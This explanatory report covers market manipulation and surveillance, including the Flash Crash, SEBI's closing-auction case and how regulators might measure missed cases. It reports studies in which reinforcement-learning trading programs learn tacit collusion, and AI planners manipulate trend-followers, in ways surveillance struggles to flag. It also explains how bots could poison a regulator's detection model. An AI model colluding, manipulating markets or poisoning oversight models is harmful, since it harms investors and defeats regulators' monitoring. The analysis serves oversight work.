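Learning programs can also harm a market without placing false orders. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated several informed traders in a market like Kyle's. Each trader ran its own reinforcement-learning program, which used past prices and its own profits to learn how much to trade. The programs couldn't communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate, but they learned to trade less aggressively than competing traders would, and earned more as a result.

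The example from Kyle's model shows why holding back pays. Suppose that two traders, instead of one, know that the $10 share is worth $11, and that the dealer still raises the price by 5 cents for every 1,000 shares of buying:

| | Shares each buys | Final price | Each one's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 6,667 | $10.67 | $2,222 |
| Both hold back | 5,000 | $10.50 | $2,500 |
| Only the first holds back | 5,000 and 7,500 | $10.63 | $1,875 and $2,813 |

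If both hold back, each earns $278 more than under competition. Either could earn another $313 by buying 7,500 shares instead, but would lose more than that if it led to even two rounds of competition.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji identify two ways in which programs reach this outcome. In the first, which they call "artificial intelligence", each program learns to limit its trading as long as prices suggest that the others are doing the same, and to trade aggressively for a while when a price has moved too far. This works only if prices reveal what the others did, so it fails when there are many random orders.

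The second is called "artificial stupidity", and it works even in a noisy market. Suppose a program tries buying 6,667 shares and random orders happen to make the trade a bad one. The program lowers its estimate of that choice and stops trying it, so it never learns that the choice is good on average. Programs are especially likely to abandon large orders this way, because bad luck costs more on them. If all the programs learn in the same way, they all settle on small orders, without punishing or even monitoring one another.

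A surveillance system would have very little to flag in either case, because nobody places a false order or cancels anything. Each program just buys fewer shares than it could. In the example, the price reaches $10.50 instead of $10.67, and a regulator who doesn't know that the share is worth $11 can't tell that anything is wrong. This harms the market because prices reflect less of what informed traders know. To find the cause, the regulator would have to test the programs, and could start by forcing one to place a large order. The others should retaliate only under the first mechanism.

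### Profiting from investors who follow trends

Goldstein and Dou have since studied AI programs that plan. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports new research on how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, which are people or funds that buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen.

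Such investors let a manipulator profit from buying and then selling, which earns nothing in Kyle's model. Suppose a speculator buys 1,000 shares at an average of $10.25, raising the price from $10.00 to $10.50. If trend-followers see the rise and push the price to $11.50, she can sell at an average of $11.25 and make $1,000.

The first purchases earn nothing by themselves, so a trading program would make them only if it planned far enough ahead to include the trend-followers' response. If one speculator's purchases were too small to start a trend, several speculators would have to coordinate. Their orders would all be genuine, and in surveillance data they would look like early buyers who sold at a good time.

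### From simulated markets to real ones

These simulations show that harmful strategies can emerge without anyone asking for them, but not how often this happens. Byrd's program could profit by spoofing because he had included ten simulated traders that relied on the order book, and he checked beforehand that spoofing would be profitable. Real traders who lose money this way may learn to ignore suspicious orders.

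The collusion results depend on programs trading repeatedly against the same rivals under fixed market rules. Real firms use different methods, retrain their models and face new competitors, which should make collusion harder. But firms that buy similar software or train on similar data may share the same biases, and shared biases are enough to produce the "artificial stupidity" form of collusion.

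The closest real evidence comes from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied stations that appeared to have adopted pricing algorithms. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted one. It is unclear how far this finding applies to a share market with hundreds of anonymous traders, because drivers can see petrol prices and stations rarely change owners.

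### Liability when nobody intended the result

Under American law, recklessness is not enough to establish spoofing, so a program's inadvertent spoofing may not be a violation, as Byrd notes. A prosecutor could still charge someone who discovered what the program was doing and left it running, so a firm would be safer if it never checked. Competition law has a similar gap, because the American ban on price-fixing applies only where there is an agreement, and the programs in the collusion study made none.

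Lawmakers could instead judge trading by its effects, as the European Union already does in part. Its Market Abuse Regulation covers orders that are likely to give misleading signals or that secure an artificial price, whatever the trader intended. A trader can defend herself by showing that she had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. India's rules contain both approaches. One provision that SEBI cites against Jane Street applies to people who "knowingly" create a misleading appearance of trading, while another forbids influencing a benchmark price and doesn't mention knowledge.

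The objection to judging trades only by their effect on prices is that lawful trades move prices too. A pension fund that sells a large holding pushes the price down, and a dealer who hedges options may change the price that determines what those options pay. *When Hedging Changes the Payoff* (2026) studies this second problem. *Option market making with hedging-induced market impact* (2025) finds that a dealer with options about to expire could profit by moving the underlying price, though only by a limited amount under its assumptions. An honest hedge and a manipulation may consist of the same orders. If trades were judged by their effects alone, dealers might hedge less near expiry or charge more for options, at ordinary investors' expense.

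Under a narrower rule, a regulator would check whether the trading was larger than its stated purpose required. For 17 January, it would compare Jane Street's purchases with the price gap between shares and options, and its sales with the shares it had to unwind. The rule still depends on someone stating a purpose, which nobody can do for a program that learned its own strategy.

The alternative is to regulate the firm's care in using a program, rather than the program's intent. Byrd suggests codifying best practices for avoiding inadvertent spoofing, and European rules already require firms to test trading algorithms before using them. A firm that skipped the tests would be liable even if it had not intended to manipulate the market. Such tests could probably catch a program like Byrd's, which spoofed on its own. They would be less useful against collusion, because a program that holds back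 only when its rivals do may not collude when the firm tests it alone.

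## What surveillance systems in use have caught and missed

Regulators tend to describe their surveillance systems by inputs such as records processed, models running and engineers hired. They publish less about results, and readers can't learn what manipulation the systems missed from the alerts that led to cases. India has one of the best-documented recent catches, because SEBI published its evidence within a week.

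### Ten minutes on 13 August

On 3 August 2026, India changed how it sets closing prices for shares that have derivatives. The closing price used to be the average price over the last half hour of trading. Now trading stops at 3:15 p.m. and the exchange calculates a reference price. From 3:20 until about 3:30 it collects orders priced within 3% of that reference. It then sets the closing price at the level where the most shares can trade. While orders come in, the exchange keeps publishing the price that would result if the auction ended at that moment.

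On 12 August, SEBI's chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, said the regulator had observed no manipulation in the auction, according to VCCircle's *SEBI sees no manipulation in stock closing auction, chief says* (2026). The trading that SEBI now calls manipulative happened the next day, when options on the Sensex, an index of 30 large Indian companies, were due to expire at the closing price.

Metropolitan Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI Ex-Parte Interim Order in the matter of manipulative trades during CAS* (2026) contains the order that SEBI issued six days later. It names Copthall Mauritius Investment, a unit of JPMorgan, and Mansi Share and Stock Broking, a Mumbai broker. SEBI links three jumps in the published index to Copthall's buy orders:

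| Time (p.m.) | Rise in the index | Copthall's buy orders, in rupees | Share of all priced buy orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:20:41 to 3:20:43 | 362 points | 666 million | 99.9% |
| 3:24:08 to 3:24:20 | 133 points | 1,266 million | 96.1% |
| 3:25:49 to 3:26:17 | 405 points | 981 million | 85.2% |

Copthall had bought Sensex calls and sold the same number of puts at the same strike prices, which amounts to buying the index. The position covered 123,400 units, so each extra point on the closing index was worth 123,400 rupees. SEBI estimates that the Sensex would otherwise have closed at about 77,840, based on that day's 0.16% fall in the Nifty, the main index of the rival National Stock Exchange. It closed at 78,080, and the 240 extra points brought Copthall 29.6 million rupees, or about $309,000. SEBI puts the added cost of Copthall's shares at 5.7 million rupees.

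Mansi allegedly pushed the index down instead. It held puts, which gain when the index falls. Between 3:21 and 3:25 it placed sell orders for 1.265 million shares in eight companies, many of them at least 2.5% below the reference price. It sold its puts while those orders held the index down, then cancelled all the orders within four seconds. The published index jumped 233 points. SEBI counts the 7.2 million rupees Mansi received for the puts as Mansi's gain, since the puts would have expired worthless. It left out a loss of 0.7 million rupees on other puts that Mansi bought and sold in the same few minutes. SEBI does not allege that the two firms worked together.

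### What Copthall could say

The evidence against Mansi resembles an ordinary spoofing case. The evidence against Copthall is more mixed, because Copthall cancelled only about a third of the shares it ordered and seems to have bought nearly all the rest. Its purchases made up 87% of the buying of Sensex shares in the auction, so the main allegation is closer to marking the close.

SEBI argues that a buyer has no economic reason to bid 3% above the reference price. That argument is weak in an auction where everybody pays the same closing price, because a buyer who bids high is more likely to get the shares and still pays only that price.

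Copthall might also have wanted shares to replace its expiring options, which were equivalent to about 9.6 billion rupees of the index. It bought 12.5 billion rupees of shares on the two main exchanges that day. An investor who replaces index options with the same amount of shares at the closing price has no reason to push that price up, because the extra she pays for the shares cancels her gain on the options. But Copthall bought only 1.9 billion rupees of shares in the Sensex auction, about a fifth of its options position, so a higher close there earned it about five times as much on the options as it added to the cost of the shares.

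The last batch of orders is the hardest to explain innocently. Copthall placed it at 3:26:14 and cancelled all of it seven seconds later. SEBI suggests the firm saw that these orders had added only 66 points and that the index had already risen enough.

JPMorgan declined to comment and Mansi did not respond, according to NDTV's *Market Regulator Bans JPMorgan Unit From Trading Over Sensex Price Rigging*. Business Standard's *JPMorgan India unit to argue that any regulatory breach was technical* (2026) reports that people familiar with the matter expected Copthall to argue that the problem was technical rather than manipulative and, for now, to ask SEBI for clarifications instead of appealing.

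Lawyers quoted in Outlook Business' *Explained* say that SEBI will have to prove intent, and that unusual, profitable trades are only circumstantial evidence of it. In May 2026, India's Supreme Court overturned SEBI's fraud findings against Reliance Industries over futures trading in 2007. According to one of the lawyers, the court held that SEBI must meet a higher standard of proof when it relies on circumstantial evidence to show manipulation.

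SEBI has lifted the trading ban on both firms after they deposited the alleged gains, according to *Sebi lifts ban on JPMorgan unit, Mansi in CAS manipulation charges* (Kochuveedan, 2026). Kochuveedan's source said that the investigation would continue and that SEBI would shortly issue a confirmatory order. The original order also barred both firms from the closing auction "until further orders", and the deposit did not end that bar.

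### How much the AI contributed

An alert from SEBI's AI and machine-learning tools was one factor behind the case, according to Bloomberg reporters Chakraborty and Bhatia, who cite people familiar with the matter. SEBI doesn't mention AI in its order. It writes only that "SEBI surveillance", which had been monitoring the auction every day, noted abnormal spikes in the index.

Those spikes were easy to detect. The exchange was publishing the index as it jumped 362 points in two seconds, and a fixed rule that flagged any move of more than 100 points in 15 seconds would have caught all three. The AI may have done something harder, such as connecting the share orders to the options, but SEBI hasn't said so.

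The auction also made SEBI's work easier. Shetty and Chakraborty point out in *Sebi's swift action against JPMorgan unit seen as warning to traders* that investigators could concentrate on one short window instead of a long stretch of continuous trading. Every order carried its owner's taxpayer number, so ranking the buyers would have been quick. In the Jane Street case, by contrast, SEBI investigated for more than a year before it acted.

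The case shows that SEBI can act within days when one firm dominates a ten-minute auction under its own name. It shows little about SEBI's recall, even for this auction. In the first few seconds, before any of the orders in the table, the index briefly dropped by 451 points, a larger move than any of the three jumps. SEBI does not name anyone as responsible for that drop and says it is still examining it.

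Traders had also complained of unexplained spikes in earlier closing sessions. Some of these may have been manipulation that SEBI missed, but honest orders could also have caused them. Outlook Business reports that the auction has attracted less than 1% of the day's share trading, so even fairly small orders can move the index. Pandey's statement that SEBI had observed no manipulation fits either explanation.

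### What SEBI says its tools do

SEBI began using an in-house AI tool called Sudarshan in 2021. Its analysts use AI to look for anomalies in trading volumes, derivatives positions and the codes that identify trading algorithms. They also compare stock tips on social media with trading to find possible pump and dumps. According to Open Magazine's *SEBI Turns to AI to Crack Down on Illegal Investment Advice*, Pandey said that SEBI uses AI to detect insider trading in real time. That can only mean flagging suspicious trades for later review, because a purchase made on a secret tip looks like any other until the news comes out.

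Chakraborty and Bhatia's sources gave them figures that mostly measure activity. SEBI's team of engineers and analysts has grown from about 20 to more than 200 in five years. It sends social media platforms as many as 7,000 removal requests a month, and its system has helped take down more than 100,000 videos. Nobody has published how many of those videos belonged to a manipulation scheme, or how many schemes went ahead unnoticed. The sources also say that machine learning has made trading alerts more targeted, but they don't give the alerts' precision before or after it was introduced.

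Chakraborty and Bhatia also report that early versions of Sudarshan had trouble with language models that hallucinated, or stated falsehoods as facts. They add that SEBI has difficulty getting enough graphics processors to expand its systems.

A more serious worry is data poisoning, which means tampering with the data a model learns from to change its behaviour. SEBI is exposed to this because it uses social media posts, which anyone can write, and many bots do. If a model learns which bursts of promotion tend to come before a pump and dump, a group planning one could first have bots promote hundreds of shares that it never trades. The model would then learn to give such bursts low scores because so many had led to nothing, and the group's real campaign might raise no alert.

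SEBI requires officials to review and adjust the output of its AI systems so that decisions comply with regulations and stand up in court. This review protects traders from false accusations, including ones based on hallucinations. It does much less against poisoning of this kind, because a successfully poisoned model produces no alert for officials to review.

### South Korea's known and unknown intervals

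South Korea also has an AI system that analyses online posts and videos alongside share prices. The Korea Exchange launched it in February 2026, so it does not yet have much of a record. The exchange identified 98 suspected cases of unfair trading in 2025, 16 of them price manipulation. That number is a weak baseline for judging the system, because a rise in 2026 could come from better detection, more manipulation or the exchange's switch from monitoring accounts to monitoring people.

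A South Korean tool for crypto markets came closer to a real test when its developers ran it on past cases. It found the suspect trading intervals that investigators already knew about, as well as new ones. Finding the known intervals is good evidence that the tool can replace hours of searching by hand. It is weaker evidence of recall, because investigators had found those intervals without the tool and may have missed harder ones.

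The new intervals could be manipulation that people had overlooked, or they could be false alerts. Only an investigation of each interval would show which. If most turned out to be manipulation, the earlier investigations missed a lot. If most were harmless, the tool's precision would be lower than its success on the known cases suggests.

### American claims and American cases

FINRA told the SEC in June that the CAT "has undoubtedly strengthened the detection of fraud, insider trading, and market manipulation". The claim is plausible because FINRA's previous system received no options data and did not receive orders and trades directly from the exchanges, so FINRA had to collect these separately and combine them. But FINRA gives no detection rate for either system, and its argument is about the data, not the models that score them.

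By January 2022, FINRA had moved most of its manipulation surveillance to deep learning. To show that the new models catch more manipulation than the old ones, FINRA would have to run both on the same trading and investigate a sample of the cases on which they disagreed.

The SEC has released one measured result, which concerns investment advisers' filings rather than trading. In a 2017 speech, its acting chief economist, Scott Bauguess, said that machine learning was five times better than chance at picking out passages in those filings that might merit a referral to enforcement. A model can be far better than chance and still be wrong most of the time. The autoencoder that Chen and Hybinette tested on Indian options did about as well by this measure, and three-quarters of the days it flagged were not on SEBI's list.

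Actual cases don't show how much the software found by itself. Brokers had noticed both the 2025 pump and dump and Harsh Patel's trading before the authorities acted. Outsiders could credit a model with a catch only if a regulator published when the model raised its alert and when the first tip or complaint arrived.

### Missing venues at JPMorgan

Surveillance can miss trading even when no one is trying to evade it. In March 2024, two American bank regulators fined JPMorgan about $348 million because its surveillance did not cover all of its trading. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, found that the bank had failed to monitor billions of instances of trading activity on at least 30 venues around the world.

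The CFTC added a $200 million penalty that May. It found that JPMorgan had for years left billions of order messages on one American exchange out of its surveillance. Most came from algorithmic trading firms that accessed the exchange through the bank. JPMorgan had not tested whether the data were complete because it assumed that data coming directly from an exchange would be. It discovered the gap in 2021, while adding a new exchange to its systems.

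JPMorgan said in a securities filing that it had found no employee misconduct, and no harm to clients or the market, in the missing data it had reviewed. If that is right, the bank may have been lucky. Regulators penalized it for not monitoring the data, and did not have to prove that it had missed any misconduct.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reported in its newsletter *Market Watch 79* (2024) that some firms had configured their alerts wrongly and that some alerts had never worked. The software that Velocity left switched off for three years and the wrong parameter at the Australian bank were similar faults. More advanced models would not have prevented any of these failures, because models can't score orders that don't reach them.

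### Why nobody notices a dead alert

An alert that doesn't work produces the same output as a working alert in a market without suspicious trading, which is nothing. How suspicious that silence should be depends on how often the alert would normally go off. If alerts occur independently and a working system would raise m of them on average over some period, the chance that it raises none is:

P(no alerts) = e^(−m)

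Suppose a spoofing alert normally goes off three times a month. The chance of a silent month is then e^(−3), or about 5%, and the chance of two in a row is about 0.25%, so somebody ought to investigate. An alert for a rare scheme might go off only once a year. Even if it worked perfectly, it would stay silent all year 37% of the time, and it would take three years of silence to reach the same 5%.

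Most alerts concern legitimate trading. These false alerts are still useful because their steady arrival shows that the software is at least running. A regulator that removes nearly all of them will save its reviewers a great deal of work, but it will also take longer to notice when an alert stops working.

Partial faults are even harder to see. Suppose a bank gets 1,000 alerts a month from 100 venues and loses the data from one venue that produces ten of them. The total drops to about 990, but a normal month can easily differ from the average by 30 or more, so reviewers have no reason to suspect that data is missing. They might notice if they counted alerts separately for each venue, unless the data had been missing from the start, because they would then have no earlier count for comparison.

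A model can also learn to treat missing data as normal. If engineers retrain an autoencoder on the incomplete records after a feed has failed, it will learn to reconstruct them accurately. A gap that might have raised an alert in the first week will no longer raise one.

The easiest precaution is to count records. Each exchange can report how many orders, changes and cancellations it sent that day, and the surveillance system can compare this with the number it received. A daily count would probably have exposed the gap in JPMorgan's exchange feed within days. It would not reveal an alert that receives all the data but has the wrong threshold. Finding that fault requires testing the alert with cases that should trigger it.

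These faults would matter more in a single national system than they do now. When an American broker's alert fails, FINRA may still notice the trading in the CAT, and if the customer uses a second broker, that broker may notice it too, as happened with Patel. If one body ran the country's only system, a misconfigured alert would affect the surveillance of every trader at once. Keeping the brokers' own surveillance would cost money and produce duplicate alerts, but it would give the regulator a way to find out that its own system had stopped producing alerts.

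## What a market crash does and does not show about manipulation

Suppose share prices fall 9% one afternoon and recover within half an hour, and the national system raises no alert. Either nobody manipulated the market, somebody did but it had nothing to do with the crash, or manipulation helped cause the crash. The system missed manipulation in the second and third cases, but prices could look the same in all three.

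Accounts of the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 disagree about the role of manipulation. The first official inquiry explained the crash without a manipulator. Five years later, the US government charged a London trader with manipulation and said it had contributed to the crash. Three academics then argued that his false orders, even if illegal, were very unlikely to have caused it.

### How honest orders can empty a market

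The noon order book had buyers for 500 shares at $9.99, 300 at $9.98 and 600 at $9.97. Suppose that further down there are also bids for 200 shares at $9.50 and 5,000 at one cent. The last is a stub quote, which a dealer posts only because the rules require her to quote some price. The market could then collapse in four steps:

| Event | Last price | Best bids left |
|---|---|---|
| A pension fund sells 800 shares | $9.98 | 600 at $9.97, 200 at $9.50 |
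| Dealers cancel bids for 500 shares | $9.98 | 100 at $9.97, 200 at $9.50 |
| The fund sells another 100 | $9.97 | 200 at $9.50, 5,000 at $0.01 |
| Stop-loss orders sell 300 | $0.01 | 4,900 at $0.01 |

The dealers cancel because they make money by reselling quickly, and they don't want to keep buying a share that may be falling for a reason they haven't heard about. A stop-loss order is a standing instruction to sell at any available price once a share falls to a set level, here $9.97. The owners wanted to avoid a large loss, but 100 of their shares sold for a cent each. If the dealers had stayed, the same 1,200 shares would have sold for at least $9.97 each.

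Automatic selling can also cause more automatic selling. Suppose a program sells futures equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. Its own sales add to that volume, and they add more if fast traders pass the contracts among themselves. If each contract changes hands five times, 100 extra sales add 500 to the volume, so the program sells 45 more in the next minute and about 20 in the one after. The selling keeps growing if each contract changes hands more than about 11 times (1 ÷ 0.09). At 12 times, for example, 100 extra sales lead to 108 more in the next minute and about 117 in the one after.

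*Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) simulates market crashes that start with a seller of this kind and involve no manipulator. When a simulated fund gets into trouble, it sells everything it owns, which spreads the fall to other assets.

### The afternoon of 6 May

Shares had already been falling that day because of the European debt crisis. This is how far the E-mini, a heavily traded future on the S&P 500 share index, stood below the previous day's close, according to slides from the SEC (2010). All times are Eastern:

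| Time | E-mini |
|---|---|
| 2:00 p.m. | −1.8% |
| 2:40 | −4.4% |
| 2:45 to 2:47 (lowest) | −9.2% |
| 3:00 | −5.1% |
| 4:00 | −3.5% |

At 2:32, a program trading for the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the company against a fall in shares it owned. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Over the next 13 minutes, investors with longer-term reasons to sell made net sales of more than 80,000 contracts. Investors with longer-term reasons to buy took only about 50,000, which left about 30,000 for other traders to buy.

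The steepest part of the fall began at about 2:41. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that the E-mini lost nearly 5% in three and a half minutes, until the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) automatically paused trading for five seconds at 2:45:28. The price rebounded almost immediately and was back at its pre-crash level by 2:55.

Most shares fell and recovered with the index. About 86% of securities stayed within 10% of their 2:40 price, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Some of the others fell through an empty order book, as in the invented example. Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent at 2:47:54, according to CME Group. By then the futures had been recovering for more than two minutes. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000. More than 20,000 trades were at prices over 60% away from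 those moments before, according to the SEC and CFTC's final report, published in September.

### Five months of reconstruction

The two agencies published a preliminary report after 12 days. Their staff had found no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism, but could not completely rule these out. They described reconstructing even a few hours of trading as "an enormous undertaking", with hundreds of millions of data points. Firms and exchanges kept their records in different formats, and collecting them was not fully automated.

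For shares, the records were not good enough to reconstruct the order books accurately, and FINRA says this is why the SEC later required the CAT. For futures, the CFTC's staff began with the ten largest buyers and ten largest sellers among thousands of accounts. That was a reasonable way to find a large sale, but it could easily miss someone whose most important orders never became trades.

The final report, on 30 September, concluded that the automated execution of a large sell order can trigger extreme price movements in a market already under stress. Varma, in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, complained that the report had impressive graphs but few convincing explanations. It is hard to blame the sale alone, because the preliminary report had noted that the same trader and others had carried out hedges of similar size before without causing a flash crash.

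Bloomberg reported in 2015 that the inquiry had not considered whether individuals manipulated the market with false orders. Andrei Kirilenko, the CFTC's former chief economist and a co-author of the report, told Bloomberg that the futures analysis had relied primarily on completed trades. Records of completed trades omit cancelled orders, so the investigators had much the same gap in their data as someone looking for the noon spoofer in the blue sheets.

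### The charges against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) alleges that he had a commercial trading program modified to place four to six very large sell orders at once. The program moved the orders with the market to keep them at least three or four price steps above the best asking price. Other traders could see the orders but were very unlikely to fill them.

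On 6 May 2010, Sarao's program ran for a short time in the morning and then from 12:17 until 2:40 p.m. In the afternoon, its sell orders grew from 3,000 contracts to 3,600, worth about $200 million, and made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the book. By the end they were nearly as large as all the buy orders combined. Sarao also placed 135 other large sell orders by hand between 1:33 and 2:45 p.m., and cancelled 132 of them without a trade.

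Bloomberg reports that CME staff saw him placing and cancelling large orders in 2009 and warned him, and that they contacted him on the day of the crash about his apparent influence on opening prices. He carried on for years. According to Hagens Berman, the whistleblower's law firm, the case against him eventually came from an anonymous outsider who spent hundreds of hours analysing data and took the results to the CFTC.

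Most outsiders could not have identified him, because the data showing who placed each futures order are confidential by law, as HuffPost's *Lessons From the "Flash Crash" Regulatory Fiasco* explains. The article also suggests that regulators were content to blame a mutual fund because the alternative was to blame a market structure they oversaw.

Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. In a parallel civil case, he agreed to pay more than $38 million, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that a judge sentenced him in 2020 to a year of home detention instead of prison because he had helped the government find other offenders. The government also used his information to reprogram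 its software for identifying manipulation, according to BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*.

Sarao admitted to manipulating the E-mini's price on the day of the crash, but not to causing the crash. The CFTC (2015) had originally alleged only that he contributed to an order-book imbalance, which contributed to market conditions, which led to the crash. His admission adds little evidence about the last two steps, because he knew what he had done but was no better placed than anyone else to know how thousands of other traders had reacted. He also faced 22 criminal charges, which gave him a strong reason to accept the government's wording.

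### Did the false orders matter?

The complaint says that the price typically rebounded when Sarao switched his program off, but on 6 May he switched it off at 2:40 and the price collapsed a minute later. The CFTC's case is better understood as a claim that the program's damage accumulated while it was running. The E-mini fell 3.6% during the time it ran that afternoon, and this may have left the market weaker, but bad news from Europe was also pushing prices down during those hours. Although the program was off by the time of the crash, Sarao's manual orders continued into it.

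Researchers have used three kinds of data to look for the cause. Kirilenko and his co-authors used the exchange's audit trail to see what each type of trader bought and sold. As summarized in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), they concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by passing contracts back and forth. Such rapid resale makes a volume-based selling program sell faster. Because their analysis was based on trades, they could not test the effect of orders that never traded.

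Aldrich and colleagues examined every order-book message, timed to the millisecond, for the ten best prices on each side. They found the imbalance the government described: sell orders had piled up in the hour before the crash, but only at prices well away from the market, where Sarao's orders were. Over a sample of days, they found little or no relationship between imbalances that deep in the book and later price changes, and any effect was tiny. They think the nervous market and Waddell & Reed's sale are enough to explain the crash.

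Experts working for the government had reached the opposite conclusion about imbalances deep in the order book. The finding by Aldrich and colleagues seems more convincing for ordinary days, but 6 May was not one. They concede that nobody could disprove afterwards that some programs were searching for deep imbalances and that this drove other traders out of the market. Their simulation shows only that a large sale could have produced such a crash.

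Aldrich and colleagues also noticed a delay, unrelated to either suspect, in reports of trades in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The delay began just as the crash started. When it reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be marked as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could no longer trust the prices on their screens. But the rapid trading may have caused the delay, and the researchers call this part of their work preliminary.

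Menkveld and Yueshen combined 25-millisecond snapshots of the order book with Waddell & Reed's own records of the sale. According to Aldrich and colleagues, Menkveld and Yueshen found large opportunities for arbitrage both before and after CME's pause. Normally, traders who see cheap futures buy them and sell SPY, which spreads the pressure of a big sale over both markets. If the price gaps between the two markets stayed open, many of these traders had probably stopped, and the futures market had to absorb more of the sale alone. Aldrich and colleagues object that 25-millisecond snapshots are too coarse to show what caused what.

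More data would narrow this dispute but probably not end it, because nobody can rerun the afternoon without Sarao's orders and researchers don't have the code of the programs that were trading. On present evidence, the second explanation looks most likely: the manipulation was real, but the crash would probably have happened without it.

### What an alert would have shown

A modern surveillance system should have little trouble with orders like Sarao's. The complaint compares them with other traders' orders on 12 days, including 6 May:

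| | Sarao's program | Other traders |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of an order | 504 contracts | 7 contracts |
| Average changes to an order | 161 | Less than 1 |
| Cancelled without any trade | Over 99% | Less than 49% (orders of similar size) |

All the trader's orders went to one exchange, so software could have flagged them within minutes. A reviewer could then have identified him and asked his broker to stop him.

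The alert would have correctly identified spoofing but would have been useless for predicting a crash. Sarao used the program on at least 442 trading days, and the Flash Crash happened on only one of them. On 4 May 2010 he switched it on 31 times and made $876,823, and the market did not collapse. An alert at two o'clock on 6 May would have looked much like one on 4 May. It also would not have settled what caused the crash, since people who know exactly what Sarao did still disagree about the cause.

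A system can also look for signs of instability rather than manipulation. WatersTechnology's *Audit Trail or Snail Trail?* reports one analyst's claim that real-time monitoring would have given more than a minute's warning before the worst of the crash in some shares. He made the claim after the event, when he knew which minutes to examine. The claim would be more persuasive with a count of how often the same signs appeared on days without a crash.

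### The fall that began with a typing error

On 2 May 2022, Sweden's main share index fell almost 8% in five minutes. A Citigroup trader in London had meant to sell $58 million of shares but had entered a sale of $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of this, according to Banking Dive, and an algorithm started selling the remaining $189 billion in small portions. It had sold about $1.4 billion when the trader cancelled the order.

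The trader had clicked through a warning on his screen, and the team that should have spotted the error was short-staffed because of a public holiday (Fortune, 2024). British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million.

As in 2010, automated selling outpaced the available buyers, and prices recovered much of the loss the same day. But this time the cause was public by the evening, because Citigroup admitted it. Before that, Reuters had attributed the fall to an error in calculating an index, according to Fortune (2022). No one could have identified the mistake from the market's own records, which contained only real orders to sell real shares. The sale was an error because the bank entered $444 billion instead of the intended $58 million, and only the bank knew the intended amount. A manipulation detector would have been correct to raise no alert.

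### Stopping trading without knowing why

CME's software paused trading at 2:45:28 without anyone needing to understand the crash. It stops trading for a few seconds if the latest trade would set off a chain of stop-loss orders that moves the price beyond a fixed range, which for the E-mini was six points either way. In the invented order book, a pause after the fund's last sale would have given buyers time to bid more than a cent before the stop-loss orders executed. Such a pause helps whether the fall began with a pension fund, a spoofer or a typing error.

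A price limit, like the 3% band in India's closing auction, works similarly, by blocking orders or trades outside a set range.

Regulators can introduce such measures before they know what caused a crash. In May 2010, while it was still investigating that month's crash, the SEC told Congress that it was working with the exchanges on trading pauses for individual shares.

Halts can do harm if they apply to only one part of a market. On 6 May, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Accenture and several other shares to let buyers arrive. Orders went instead to other venues with even fewer buyers, and CME Group's account links this to the shares' continued fall. Others believe the slowdown helped. Even the five-second pause in futures trading may have helped less than people think, if traders came back because late prices were labelled.

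Letting an AI alert stop trading by itself would be a mistake. In the earlier example of a national market, the model raised 10,090 alerts a day, of which 90 were correct. If each alert paused one share for five minutes, each share in a market of 5,000 would be paused about twice a day on average, nearly always because of a false alert.

Halts that depend on a model's score would also make dealers bid for fewer shares. Dealers can plan for a halt at a published price, but they couldn't plan for these, and they might get stuck with shares they can't resell. The order book would then be emptier when sellers most need buyers. A manipulator who liked the current price of a share just before her options expired could also trigger a halt deliberately, by placing orders that look like spoofing, to freeze the price there.

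An automatic halt would not have worked well against Sarao either. It would have paused one of the world's busiest futures markets up to 31 times on 4 May, interrupting everyone's trading because of one man's conduct. It makes more sense to base halts on prices and use alerts to decide whom to call.

### What to conclude when the system was silent

How far the lack of an alert should reassure anyone depends on recall. Imagine 1,000 crashes, of which 100 involved manipulation. That proportion is a guess, and the figures leave false alerts aside:

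| Crashes with no alert | Recall of 80% | Recall of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| With manipulation | 20 | 80 |
| Without manipulation | 900 | 900 |
| Chance that there was manipulation | 2% | 8% |

Before the system reported anything, the chance of manipulation was 10%. If the system finds nothing, that chance falls to 2% for the better system but only to 8% for the worse one. A regulator that says its system found nothing therefore tells the public very little unless it can also state the system's recall.

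A crash without an alert is equally weak evidence against the system. Someone who thought the two recall figures equally likely should raise the chance of the lower figure only from 50% to 52%, because a system with either figure would issue no alert in most crashes. If investigators then proved that this crash did involve manipulation, the chance would rise to 80%. The missed manipulation, rather than the crash, should therefore reduce trust in the system, whether or not the manipulation caused the crash.

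If the system produces no alerts during a crash, it has probably stopped receiving data or stopped working. Dealers cancel orders in huge numbers during a crash, so a working system should produce more false alerts than usual.

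## How to measure the manipulation a system misses

Missed cases produce no alerts, so a regulator can't calculate its system's recall from the alerts alone. It can estimate recall with artificial cases, random reviews, known cases, comparisons with other sources of detection, or a statistical model, but all five methods can make the system look better than it is.

### Inserting artificial cases

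In a seeded test, an auditor creates artificial cases of manipulation, inserts them into a copy of the trading data and counts how many the system flags. The auditor has to use a copy because placing false orders on a real exchange would mislead investors.

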